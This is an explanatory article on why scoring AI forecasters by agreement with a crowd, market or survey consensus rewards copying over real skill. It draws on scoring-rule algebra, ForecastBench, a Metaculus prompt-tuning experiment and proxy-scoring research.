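# Agreement with expert consensus mistaken for forecasting skill in AI forecasters

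## What does it mean to grade a forecast against a consensus?

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened, to tell good forecasters from lucky or careless ones. Since the early 2020s, researchers have applied it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can put a probability on an election result, a war or an interest-rate decision. Because outcomes take time to arrive, evaluators often compare forecasts with a consensus instead. A consensus is the combined forecast of others, such as a survey median, a crowd aggregate, a prediction-market price or a leading institution's published forecast. Consensus scoring means grading a forecast by its closeness to that number, or using the number in place of an outcome that nobody knows yet.

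Grading a forecast against a consensus has a sound basis, since a combined forecast usually beats most of the individual forecasts that go into it. But a system can get a good grade by repeating the consensus and a poor one by using information the consensus lacks. We start with the ordinary case, in which the evaluator knows the outcome.

### Questions and outcomes

A probability forecast is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is. It needs a question with a checkable answer. Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of users, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. A better question is what score the country will get in a named annual report on political freedom.

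A question resolves when someone with authority over it declares the answer, called the resolved outcome, under rules written in advance. On Metaculus only administrators can do this. For a question on whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, they declared the answer No because the rate fell below 5% before then. Some questions never get a resolved outcome, so they are never scored. The administrators mark a question Ambiguous if reports of the event conflict, and annul it if an assumption behind it fails.

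### The Brier score and the log score

The usual grade for forecasts on yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, while the consensus is 60%. Each is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. If the cut comes, the forecaster scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and the consensus scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores 0.49 and the consensus 0.36. The forecaster therefore beats the consensus by 0.07 if the cut comes and trails it by 0.13 if it doesn't.

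The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. When an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when f equals p. With a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 60% has 0.22 and a forecast of 90% has 0.25. The simpler rule of scoring by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would do best by claiming 100%, with an expected gap of 0.30 against 0.42 for reporting 70%.

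Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because Brier scores are hard to read. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always answering 50% gives 50% and perfect foresight gives 100%. It ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. On a single question, however, it depends only on the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome, so the argument that forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe rests on the Brier score.

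The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and the maximum is 0. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by about 2.3 if it does not.

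### Where a consensus comes from

The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* dates from 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, took it over in 1990. Each quarter the bank asks a panel of economists for their projections and publishes the means and medians. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reports median projections from 32 forecasters of 2.5% annualized growth and 4.2% unemployment for that quarter.

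A crowd aggregate combines forecasts from anyone who joins a platform. Metaculus's community prediction, for example, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

On Polymarket, an online prediction market, people buy and sell shares priced between $0 and $1, and the site presents the price as a probability. If the best offer to buy a "Yes" share is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, the site displays the midpoint, 37 cents, or 37%. When the gap between the two offers is wider than ten cents, it shows the last traded price instead, which can be out of date in a market with little trading. Economists have begun to treat prediction-market prices as a benchmark. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared prices on the US exchange Kalshi with older survey and market-based forecasts and judged them a valuable benchmark for researchers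 and policymakers.

An official forecast comes from one institution. For the *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*, teams at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) project the economies of individual countries, and the staff add up the results and revise them until they are consistent with one another. The IMF publishes the full forecast twice a year, and many of its series run five years ahead.

Consensus forecasts are worth consulting because combining individual forecasts partly cancels their errors. According to Metaculus, this requires that the forecasters not share the same bias.

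### Why evaluators reach for it

The simplest reason to grade a forecast against a consensus is that waiting for the outcome takes time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal test as asking about the future, collecting predictions, waiting, and then scoring them. They note that this can take months or years.

Questions on ForecastBench, a public benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, can take years to resolve. The benchmark combines questions from prediction platforms with questions generated from data series, such as the monthly count of protests in Niger, and some of the data questions run ten years ahead (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). Some platform questions have resolution dates as late as December 31, 2050, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting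 system. In July 2024 the institute put 90 platform questions to a group of superforecasters, people whom the Good Judgment Project or its successor company selected for sustained top accuracy on resolved questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed reanalysis of the benchmark, found that 57 of the 90 had resolved by August 11, 2026.

Early results are also skewed because the resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison.

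Even a resolved question gives little evidence of skill. If the true chance is 70%, the earlier forecast of 70% scores better than the forecast of 60% by an average of 0.01 per question, but on any one question it scores either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. A grade against the consensus doesn't have this noise, because it is the same whether or not the event happens.

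Developers want to know quickly whether a change to their system helped. Many use a backtest, a test on past questions in which the model is meant to use only information available at the time. This gives an immediate score but risks leakage, where the model learns the outcome from its training data or search results. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for an instant measure that needs neither outcomes nor a crowd. They tested whether a model's answers contradict one another, for instance by giving both major parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. Their consistency measures correlated with the Brier scores calculated once outcomes were known. Consistency is still only a proxy for accuracy, and a consensus is easier to obtain.

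### Four roles for a consensus

"Compared with the consensus" can describe quite different procedures. The table applies each to the same forecast of 70% on the interest-rate question, when the consensus is 60%.

| Role of the consensus | Grade for the 70% forecast |
|---|---|
| Answer key | (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01, whatever the central bank does |
| Stand-in for an unknown outcome | 0.01 until the question resolves, then 0.09 or 0.49 |
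| Baseline to beat | 0.07 better than the consensus if the cut comes, 0.13 worse if it does not |
| Input the forecaster can see | 0.09 or 0.49, from a forecaster who saw the 60% before answering |

In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) test models on 2,256 questions from Metaculus. They check a model's answers against the resolved outcomes, but they grade its confidence against a consensus. The grade is the squared difference between the model's confidence and a "gold confidence", which they compute from the last community prediction before the question resolved. They reason, fairly, that an outcome is only yes or no, while the crowd's probability is some evidence of how uncertain the matter was.

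For yes/no questions, however, the method's formula converts a crowd probability of 50% on the correct answer to a gold confidence of 0.5, and 100% to only 0.73. A model that is right and completely certain therefore receives a penalty of at least 0.07, even when the crowd was certain too. The crowd's last prediction also reflects news up to the end of the question, which a model without search cannot have seen.

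A consensus can stand in for the outcome until the outcome is known. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to score forecasts on unresolved platform questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once a question resolved, the outcome replaced the crowd forecast. They argued that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches, which makes them a better substitute for questions close to resolving than for questions years away. The market scores that Dominus recomputed in August 2026 were based on resolved questions.

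Evaluators first score every forecaster against the outcome, then compare those scores with a baseline. Metaculus' Peer score, for example, is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question, times 100. The Peer scores on any one question sum to zero, and the community prediction tends to score above zero. Dominus calculated that, as of August 11, 2026, a forecaster who submitted the market price in the prompt, unchanged, would have a Brier Index of 70.93 on ForecastBench's market questions. A model with a lower score did worse than it would have by copying the price. The baseline can also be a panel of people. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a live benchmark, professional forecasters answer a subset of the questions given to the bots.

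A forecaster who can see the consensus can use it as an input. ForecastBench calls the number in its prompts the freeze value. For a platform question, this is the crowd or market forecast on the day the institute built the question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes separate leaderboards for models that receive the market forecast and models that do not. Metaculus initially hides the community prediction on many tournament questions, because forecasters could otherwise earn decent scores by submitting it unchanged or nearly so.

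A model may have seen the consensus number even if the prompt leaves it out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point to a question on the site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets in public, since May 2023. A model can pick up such forecasts from its training data or a web search.

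A benchmark can use the consensus in several roles at once. If a model sees a price of 60% and the evaluator then uses that same price in place of the outcome, the model gets a perfect score of 0 by repeating the price, even before the event is resolved.

### Accuracy and contribution

A forecast's accuracy is how close it comes to the truth, which the Brier and log scores measure. Its contribution is what it adds to what people already knew. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a paper from a group that builds forecasting systems, proposes reporting the two separately, because the Brier score cannot distinguish a forecaster who reads the market price from one who reasons independently to the same number. To measure contribution, the group starts with a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, adds the forecast,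 and counts any improvement in fit as independent information.

A forecaster that accurately copies the market price is useful to someone who has no access to that price, but it gives nothing new to a trader who already has it.

A forecaster can also score worse than the consensus and still contribute information. Suppose the consensus is 50% on each of 100 questions, and a forecaster answers either 95% or 5% and leans the right way on 70 of them. The forecaster's Brier score is about 0.27, worse than the consensus score of 0.25, because the 30 confident mistakes add so much to the score. But anyone who noticed the pattern could replace every 95% with 70% and every 5% with 30%, and would score 0.21. Comparing Brier scores would rank this forecaster below one who only copied the consensus and so added nothing to it.

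## Why does scoring against a consensus reward copying?

A forecaster that copies the consensus gets the best possible score when the evaluator scores forecasts against the consensus, but only matches the consensus's score when the evaluator uses the actual outcome. This follows from the algebra of the scoring rules, both for probabilities and for numerical forecasts such as growth rates. How much harm this does in practice depends on how good the forecasters are.

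### Yes/no questions

Suppose the consensus gives an event a probability of q, and the evaluator treats q as the true chance. A forecast of p then has a squared error of (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected Brier score is the weighted average of the two:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same for every forecaster. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best grade by submitting the consensus. Some evaluators leave out the last term and use the squared distance (p − q)², which ranks forecasters in the same order.

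Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9 and the consensus is 0.7. The table gives the expected Brier scores (lower is better) of a forecaster who knows the true chance, one who copies the consensus, and one who always answers 0.5.

| Forecast | Score with the consensus as the outcome | Score with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the true chance) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 (the consensus) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
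| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who knows the true chance beats the copier by 0.04 when scored on real outcomes, but trails the copier by 0.04 when scored against the consensus, tying with the forecaster who always answers 50%. The two gaps are always the same size, (t − q)², where t is the true chance and q is the consensus. So the further the consensus is from the true chance, the more consensus scoring penalizes a forecaster who knows the true chance and reports it.

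Collecting more questions doesn't correct the ranking, because consensus scoring puts the forecasters in the wrong order on every such question. With real outcomes, the better forecaster's average lead would reach twice its standard error after about 36 independent questions like this one.

The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe an event has, but when the consensus replaces the outcome, they do best by predicting the consensus, even if they disagree with it.

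Consensus scoring can still rank some forecasters correctly. If two forecasters give probabilities p₁ and p₂ for an event whose true probability is t, scoring them against the consensus q instead of t changes the difference between their expected Brier scores by 2(p₁ − p₂)(t − q). This change averages to zero over many questions if the forecasters' disagreements are unrelated to the consensus's errors. That may be roughly true of two weak models, one of which misreads questions more often than the other. But if one forecaster leans more toward the truth than the other on questions where the consensus is wrong, the comparison is biased against that forecaster.

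### Numerical forecasts

The same problem arises with forecasts of quantities such as inflation or growth. Write the forecaster's error as the forecast minus the actual value, and the error of the consensus in the same way. The actual value cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the distance between the forecast and the consensus is simply the difference between their errors. If neither is biased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average, then

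mean squared distance = variance of the forecaster's error + variance of the consensus error − 2 × covariance of the two errors

The covariance measures how much the forecaster's errors and the consensus's errors move together. Because the formula subtracts it, a forecaster who makes the same mistakes as the consensus scores better than an equally accurate forecaster who makes different ones. If the forecasts are biased, the formula also adds the square of the difference between their biases. A forecaster who puts inflation half a point too high on average is therefore not penalized for that bias if the consensus shares it.

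In the following example, the consensus has a typical error of 1.0 percentage point, where "typical" means the root mean square (the square root of the average squared error).

| Forecaster | Typical error against outcomes | Typical distance from the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independent, more accurate than the consensus | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Equally accurate, but with errors that correlate 0.8 with those of the consensus | 0.8 | 0.6 |
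| Copier who adds random noise of 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.2 |

The copier gets the best score even though it is the least accurate of the four forecasters, and the independent forecaster gets the worst even though it is more accurate than the consensus. A forecaster with perfect foresight still has a distance of 1.0, because its distance from the consensus equals the consensus's error. The two forecasters with errors of 0.8 are equally useful to someone who has no other forecast, but one scores more than twice as well as the other.

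Averaging the independent forecaster's prediction with the consensus also reduces the typical error to 0.64 points, while averaging the copier's prediction with the consensus leaves it at about 1.0.

A model can benefit from being scored against a consensus without seeing that consensus. If it learned economics from the same reports and commentary that the surveyed economists read, its errors may resemble theirs, and that resemblance alone would bring its forecasts closer to the survey median.

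### Grading open questions against the current crowd

ForecastBench was originally designed to grade unresolved platform questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. Under that rule, more than a third of the scores on platform questions given to superforecasters in July 2024 would still have been based on the crowd forecast two years later.

The crowd forecast used for grading is newer than the one a copier would have seen, which weakens the advantage of copying. Suppose one model copies a price of 0.7 while another forecasts 0.9. If the price has risen to 0.85 by the time of grading, the copier's squared error is 0.0225 and the other model's is 0.0025. The second model scores better whenever the price has passed 0.8, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Grading against a later price therefore rewards a forecaster for noticing something before the crowd does.

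If a market's price stays at 0.7 until the event happens, every interim grade against that price favors a forecaster who copies it. In a market that already uses all available information, today's price is the best estimate of tomorrow's, so no forecaster can expect to score better by forecasting something different. The crowd's forecast is the best substitute for the outcome just before a question resolves, when evaluators need a substitute least because they will soon know the outcome.

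Interim scores are also on a different scale from final ones. A forecast of 70% that matches the true chance averages 0.21 against outcomes, but it scores 0 against a crowd forecast of 70%. Average scores on a leaderboard that combines the two will therefore get worse as questions resolve, even if nobody's forecasting has changed. ForecastBench now uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results. Adjusting for difficulty can make scores from different sets of questions more comparable, but it can't correct the ranking of two forecasters who are scored against a market price.

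### How Metaculus tuned a prompt against its crowd

In 2025 Metaculus tried using consensus scoring to improve its forecasting bots, which send each question to a language model and submit the answer. Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, published that June by Benjamin Wilson, describes an automated search for better prompts. Wilson used 342 open yes/no questions, each with more than 15 human forecasters and no outcome yet.

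The search began with Metaculus' standard prompt, which tells the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each answer could come about. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, another AI model, then drafted 25 alternatives using web research. The optimizer tested each prompt on 112 training questions, kept the five with the best scores, and had Gemini rewrite and combine them into 25 new ones. It repeated this until it had tested 100 prompts, and the best few were then tested on the other 230 questions. The forecasting model received recent news on each question from a search service, AskNews, but the standard prompt had no place for the community prediction, so the model could learn to reason more like the crowd but could not copy the crowd's number from the prompt.

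To score the prompts without waiting for outcomes, Wilson used an "expected baseline score". Metaculus' ordinary Baseline score is a log score rescaled so that answering 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The expected version is the average Baseline score that a forecast p would earn if the community prediction c were the true probability:

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

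Higher scores are better, and the best forecast is again p = c. If the community prediction is 0.7, copying it scores 11.9, while forecasting 0.9 scores −10.3, which is worse than answering 50%. But if the true chance is 0.9, the real Baseline scores will average 53.1 for the forecast of 0.9 and 36.3 for the copy. The reversal is larger than with the Brier score because the log score penalizes confident disagreement more heavily.

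On the 230 test questions, the community prediction had an expected score of 38.8, the highest any forecaster could get. The table shows how three models scored with the standard prompt and with the better of their two optimized prompts.

| Model | Standard prompt | Best optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI's small model) | −6.35 | 11.72 |
| GPT-4.1 (its larger version) | 15.02 | 21.53 |
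| DeepSeek-R1 (a Chinese reasoning model) | 20.30 | 18.11 |

The weakest model gained the most, while the strongest did not improve. For GPT-4.1, the 90% confidence intervals of the two prompts overlap, and Metaculus called the improvement moderate. A program that submitted the community prediction would have beaten the best GPT-4.1 prompt by 17 points.

The maximum of 38.8 depends only on how confident the crowd was, not how accurate. A crowd that gave 1% or 99% on every question would set a maximum of 91.9, however often it was wrong. A low score also doesn't show whether a bot is more or less accurate than the crowd. GPT-4.1 with its standard prompt was 23.8 points short of the maximum, and the forecaster in the example above who knew the true chance was 22.2 points short. Other evidence suggested that the bots of the time were weak, since a team of professional forecasters beat a team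 of the best bots by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025.

Wilson acknowledged that the score penalizes a bot for predicting better than the community, but argued that a bot that could maximize it could replace most forecasting platforms. This is a reasonable aim for a bot meant to answer questions that no crowd has considered, where a cheap substitute for a crowd would be valuable. But reaching the maximum would show only that the bot had matched the crowd, not whether it could do better.

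Wilson also compared the score with results from an earlier tournament, held in the first quarter of 2025, in which OpenAI's o1 beat DeepSeek-R1 and both beat GPT-4o. The three models ranked in the same order by expected baseline score on the training questions, although the error bars overlapped. This is some evidence that consensus scoring could rank models that were well below the crowd's level.

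### The tuned prompt on live questions

Metaculus then ran the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt in its Fall 2025 bot tournament, which scores forecasts on real outcomes. The bot with the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the bot with the standard prompt, over about 350 questions each. Metaculus reported this in May 2026, in a review of 11 of its own analyses, and advised against training prompts to stay close to the community prediction.

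It offered four possible reasons, none of which it had tested:

- The community predictions may have been out of date. A bot that had read the latest news would then lose points for using it.
- The prompt may have learned to predict people's opinions instead of events.
- The search ran each prompt once per question, while Metaculus' live bots forecast five times and submit a combined answer. A prompt that is best for single forecasts may not be best for the combination.
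- The questions may not have been representative. The search used only yes/no questions with a sizable crowd, while the tournaments also include numerical and multiple-choice questions.

The first two are problems with using a consensus as the target. The other two could have spoiled any quick test, including one scored against real outcomes. The result is therefore consistent with the algebra, but it doesn't show that consensus scoring caused it.

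The gap is also small, at about two points, which means that the tuned bot gave, on average, a few percent less probability to what actually happened. Metaculus' bots typically have 95% confidence intervals of about four points on either side over 300 questions. The interval for the difference should be narrower, because both prompts used the same model on nearly the same questions and much of their luck was shared, but chance could still explain the gap.

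The evidence from the next tournament was less clear. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* ranks 65 of the organization's own bots on questions from January to April 2026. A GPT-4.1 bot with the optimized prompt came seventh, with an average score of 6.84 (95% confidence interval 3.10 to 10.57). It scored higher than bots using OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 at its ordinary setting (6.47) and GPT-5.1 (4.56).

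The obvious comparison, a plain GPT-4.1 bot, is not in the published top 12. If one took part, it scored no more than the twelfth-place bot's 5.89, so the tuned prompt was ahead by about a point or more, the opposite of the Fall result. The intervals of all these bots overlap heavily, and we can't tell from either season whether the tuning helped or hurt.

Seventh place is also consistent with the algebra, because GPT-4.1 started well below the crowd, and a weak forecaster that moves toward a good consensus usually becomes more accurate. Copying hurts accuracy only once a forecaster knows something the crowd doesn't. Metaculus made a similar point about its strongest bots, which are now close enough to the community prediction that it gives them little guidance.

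### What bot makers reported

Metaculus also asks tournament entrants how they built their bots. Among the Fall 2025 prize winners, those who tested their bots against the community prediction tended to score lower than the others, with a correlation of −0.32 (p = 0.08). If there were no real link, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 8% of the time.

This is weak evidence. Only 39 developers replied to Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, and 29 of them had won prizes. The pattern appeared only among the winners and did not distinguish them from non-winners. The survey also covered many other bot features, and with that many comparisons, some will look meaningful by chance.

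The correlation reversed the following season. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers Spring 2026, found a correlation of +0.17 between testing against community predictions and the bot's score. With 37 answers, that is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.32), and none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The surveys therefore don't show that developers who use consensus scoring build worse bots.

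A bot can use a consensus as an input without being scored against it. In the Spring survey, bots that looked up similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets scored somewhat higher (r = +0.34), though this correlation was also not significant after the correction. One developer quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* said that combining base rates with market and community forecasts had helped more than clever prompting. When the score depends on the outcome, a bot can follow the market price where it has nothing to add and gain by departing from it where it does, whereas under consensus scoring any departure from the consensus lowers its score.

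### Training on outcomes instead

Some developers train their models on questions that have already resolved, and reward the model according to what happened. The model then gets its best expected score by giving the true probability, whatever the consensus was. Each outcome is a noisy signal, but the noise averages out over many questions, while the errors of a consensus don't if the same mistakes recur across questions.

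Metaculus reviewed several such systems. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.211 with prompting alone. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. The model's Baseline score on resolved Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These scores are based on real outcomes and a different set of questions, so they are not comparable with the 38.8 maximum in the prompt experiment. Researchers at the Max Planck Society built a third system, OpenForecaster, which also learned from resolved questions.

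Learning from outcomes doesn't require training a whole model. Metaculus used the results of two earlier tournaments to fit a simple curve that converts a bot's raw probabilities into better-calibrated ones. The curve improved the average Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016.

The main danger with resolved questions is leakage, and telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Metaculus cites the study *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked to pretend they didn't know the outcome. One developer in the bot makers' survey advised others to distrust backtests and to generate questions that resolve soon. Such questions give quick feedback from real events without relying on a crowd.

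Outcome training has some support from live tests. Foresight-32B ranked first on the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live forecasting benchmark. A later model from the same developer, Foresight-v3, ranked fourth on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard with a Brier Index of 67.7, against 69.3 for the superforecaster median, according to Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*. But these results can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of target. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same questions, once against the consensus and once against the outcomes, and compare the two on new questions.

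## When is agreement with other forecasters good evidence of skill?

Agreement with other forecasters is good evidence of skill when the forecasters reach their answers separately. Accurate forecasters agree because each is close to the truth, while inaccurate ones make different mistakes and so agree less often with anyone. Researchers have used this to find good forecasters before knowing any outcomes. In one test, grading people against a crowd picked the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for grading them against outcomes.

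The method works only if the forecasters do not see the combined forecast, their errors are largely independent, and the crowd is accurate on average.

### Why accurate judges agree with one another

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out the argument for yes/no questions. Suppose one judge is right with probability p, and another, who serves as the benchmark, is right with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their expected rate of agreement is

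pb + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Now compare two judges, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, to the same benchmark. Their rates of agreement differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(2b − 1)

If the benchmark is right more than half the time, the more accurate judge agrees with it more often. For example, when the benchmark is right 70% of the time, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with it on 62% of questions, and a judge with 60% accuracy agrees on 54%.

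Because an evaluator may not know whether any particular benchmark is good, Kurvers and colleagues averaged each judge's agreement with everyone else in the pool. A more accurate judge still has a higher average agreement, provided that the others are right more than half the time on average.

Agreement with a consensus separates good forecasters from bad ones better than agreement with a single person does. If 25 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time. Judges with 80% and 60% accuracy would differ by only 4 percentage points in how often they agree with one member of that group, but by 14 points in how often they agree with its majority.

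The same reasoning applies to numerical forecasts, because the covariance term is zero when errors are independent. The independent forecaster in the earlier example, with a typical error of 0.8 points, was 1.28 points from the consensus. An unbiased, independent forecaster with a typical error of 0.6 points would be 1.17 points away. Distance from the consensus ranks these two forecasters correctly, even though neither is close to it.

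### Agreement among doctors and forecasters

Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four existing datasets. For each person, they calculated the average percentage of answers that person shared with each of the others, and compared it with the person's accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put people in the same order and 0 if the measures are unrelated.

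| Judges | Questions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of a general-knowledge study | 1,000 questions on which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

The forecasts came from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, with questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The researchers kept only people who had answered all 94 questions, and these people were probably more committed than the average participant. The project also included team competitions, so some of these forecasters may have discussed the questions with others.

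These correlations arise partly because agreement and accuracy were measured on the same questions, and anyone who agrees with a correct majority is also correct. In a harder test, the researchers selected people by their agreement on one set of questions and measured their accuracy on a different set. These people were substantially more accurate than average in all four datasets, and 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify them.

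The same pattern held for the majority answers of randomly formed groups of three. Groups whose members agreed more were more accurate, mainly because their members were better individually. This runs against the common advice to build groups from people who disagree, but two equally accurate forecasters still gain more from combining their answers if they make different mistakes.

Real judges also share some of their errors, and in these datasets their decisions were moderately correlated. Kurvers and colleagues tested the effect of this by simulating groups of ten in which nine members copied the tenth's pattern of right and wrong answers to varying degrees. Agreement was still correlated with accuracy in almost every setting where the average judge was right more than half the time. Stronger copying weakened the correlation, which disappeared when copying was at its maximum and each judge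 made only ten decisions.

The main weakness was that agreement was related to accuracy only on questions that most people got right, which the researchers called "kind", and not on those that most got wrong, which they called "wicked". Agreement can therefore help identify people who are good at questions the crowd can answer, but not people who can answer questions the crowd gets wrong. A forecaster hired to improve on a market would need to be able to answer those questions.

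### Grading forecasters before the outcome is known

Telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. Participants in that project needed nine months to build up such a record. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied a quicker method, which grades each forecast by its squared distance from a proxy, an immediately available estimate of the probability.

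This is a form of consensus scoring, and the authors proved when it rewards honest forecasts. The proxy must be unbiased, meaning that across events with a true chance t, its average is t. For a forecast f made without seeing the proxy, the expected squared distance is then

(f − t)² + variance of the proxy

Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is smallest when f equals t.

Suppose the true chance is 70%, and the crowd is equally likely to say 60% or 80%. A forecaster who answers 70% has an expected squared distance from the crowd's forecast of 0.01, while one who answers 60% has 0.02. The crowd is always wrong by 10 points, but because it errs equally in both directions, 70% is still the answer with the lowest expected squared distance for forecasters who can't see the crowd's forecast.

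Witkowski and colleagues used the average forecast, pushed toward 0 or 1, as their proxy, so an average of 70% became about 84%. This adjustment makes sense because forecasters often have different evidence. For example, a coin might be equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. If two people each flip it once in private and both see heads, each should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. If the two had watched the same flip, 68% would be correct and no adjustment would be needed.

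The researchers tested the method on the third year of the Good Judgment Project. They used each person's average forecast from a question's first week, which gave them 426 forecasters and 98 questions. In 210 pairs of forecasters, both people had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, the researchers scored both people against the proxy on up to 30 questions, then checked whether the person with the better score also scored better against outcomes on 30 other questions.

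With 30 questions, grading against the proxy and grading against outcomes picked the same winner 65% of the time. Outcome scores from two different sets of 30 questions agreed only 71% of the time, so outcome scores are noisy too. After correcting for this noise, the researchers estimated that grading against the proxy identified the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, and grading against outcomes 82%. They described the proxy as achieving about 89% of the performance of outcomes. Since a coin toss would be right half the time, it is fairer to compare the gains over chance, which are 23 and 32 percentage points and put the proxy at roughly 70%.

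With four or fewer questions, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes. Scoring against a single outcome rewards anyone who leaned the right way, even foolishly, whereas scoring against a crowd forecast penalizes extreme guesses whatever happens. With more questions, outcome scores improved faster, and the proxy seemed to be leveling off below them, which the authors took as a sign that it was slightly biased.

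These forecasters had no reason to imitate the crowd, because nobody paid them based on the proxy. The 73% figure therefore applies to people who were trying to predict events, and it may not hold for a system that developers have tuned to match a crowd.

### Paying people to predict another group

Some questions never get an outcome. For example, nobody will observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a policy the government didn't adopt. Other questions take decades to resolve, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed supplementing the usual accuracy scores with measures of how well people predict one another's judgments.

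*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduced and tested one such measure, also called reciprocal scoring. Organizers recruit people with good records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person for being close to the other group's median. If the groups can't communicate and everyone expects the others to be competent and to try hard, a person's best guess at that median is usually their own honest estimate.

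The paper models a forecaster who cares partly about the truth and partly about matching the others. If α is the weight on the truth and π the weight on matching, the best forecast is

(α × estimate of the truth + π × estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster has only one unbiased piece of evidence and no reason to think the others' evidence leans either way. The two estimates are therefore the same number, and the forecaster reports it.

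The result changes if a forecaster knows something the others don't. The paper gives the example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. A forecaster who has read it would do best to ignore it, because the other group's median won't reflect it. The paper proposes using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This solves the problem for evidence that others will probably find. Forecasters still get no credit for using evidence that only they would ever find, although it is the most valuable kind to someone who already has the consensus.

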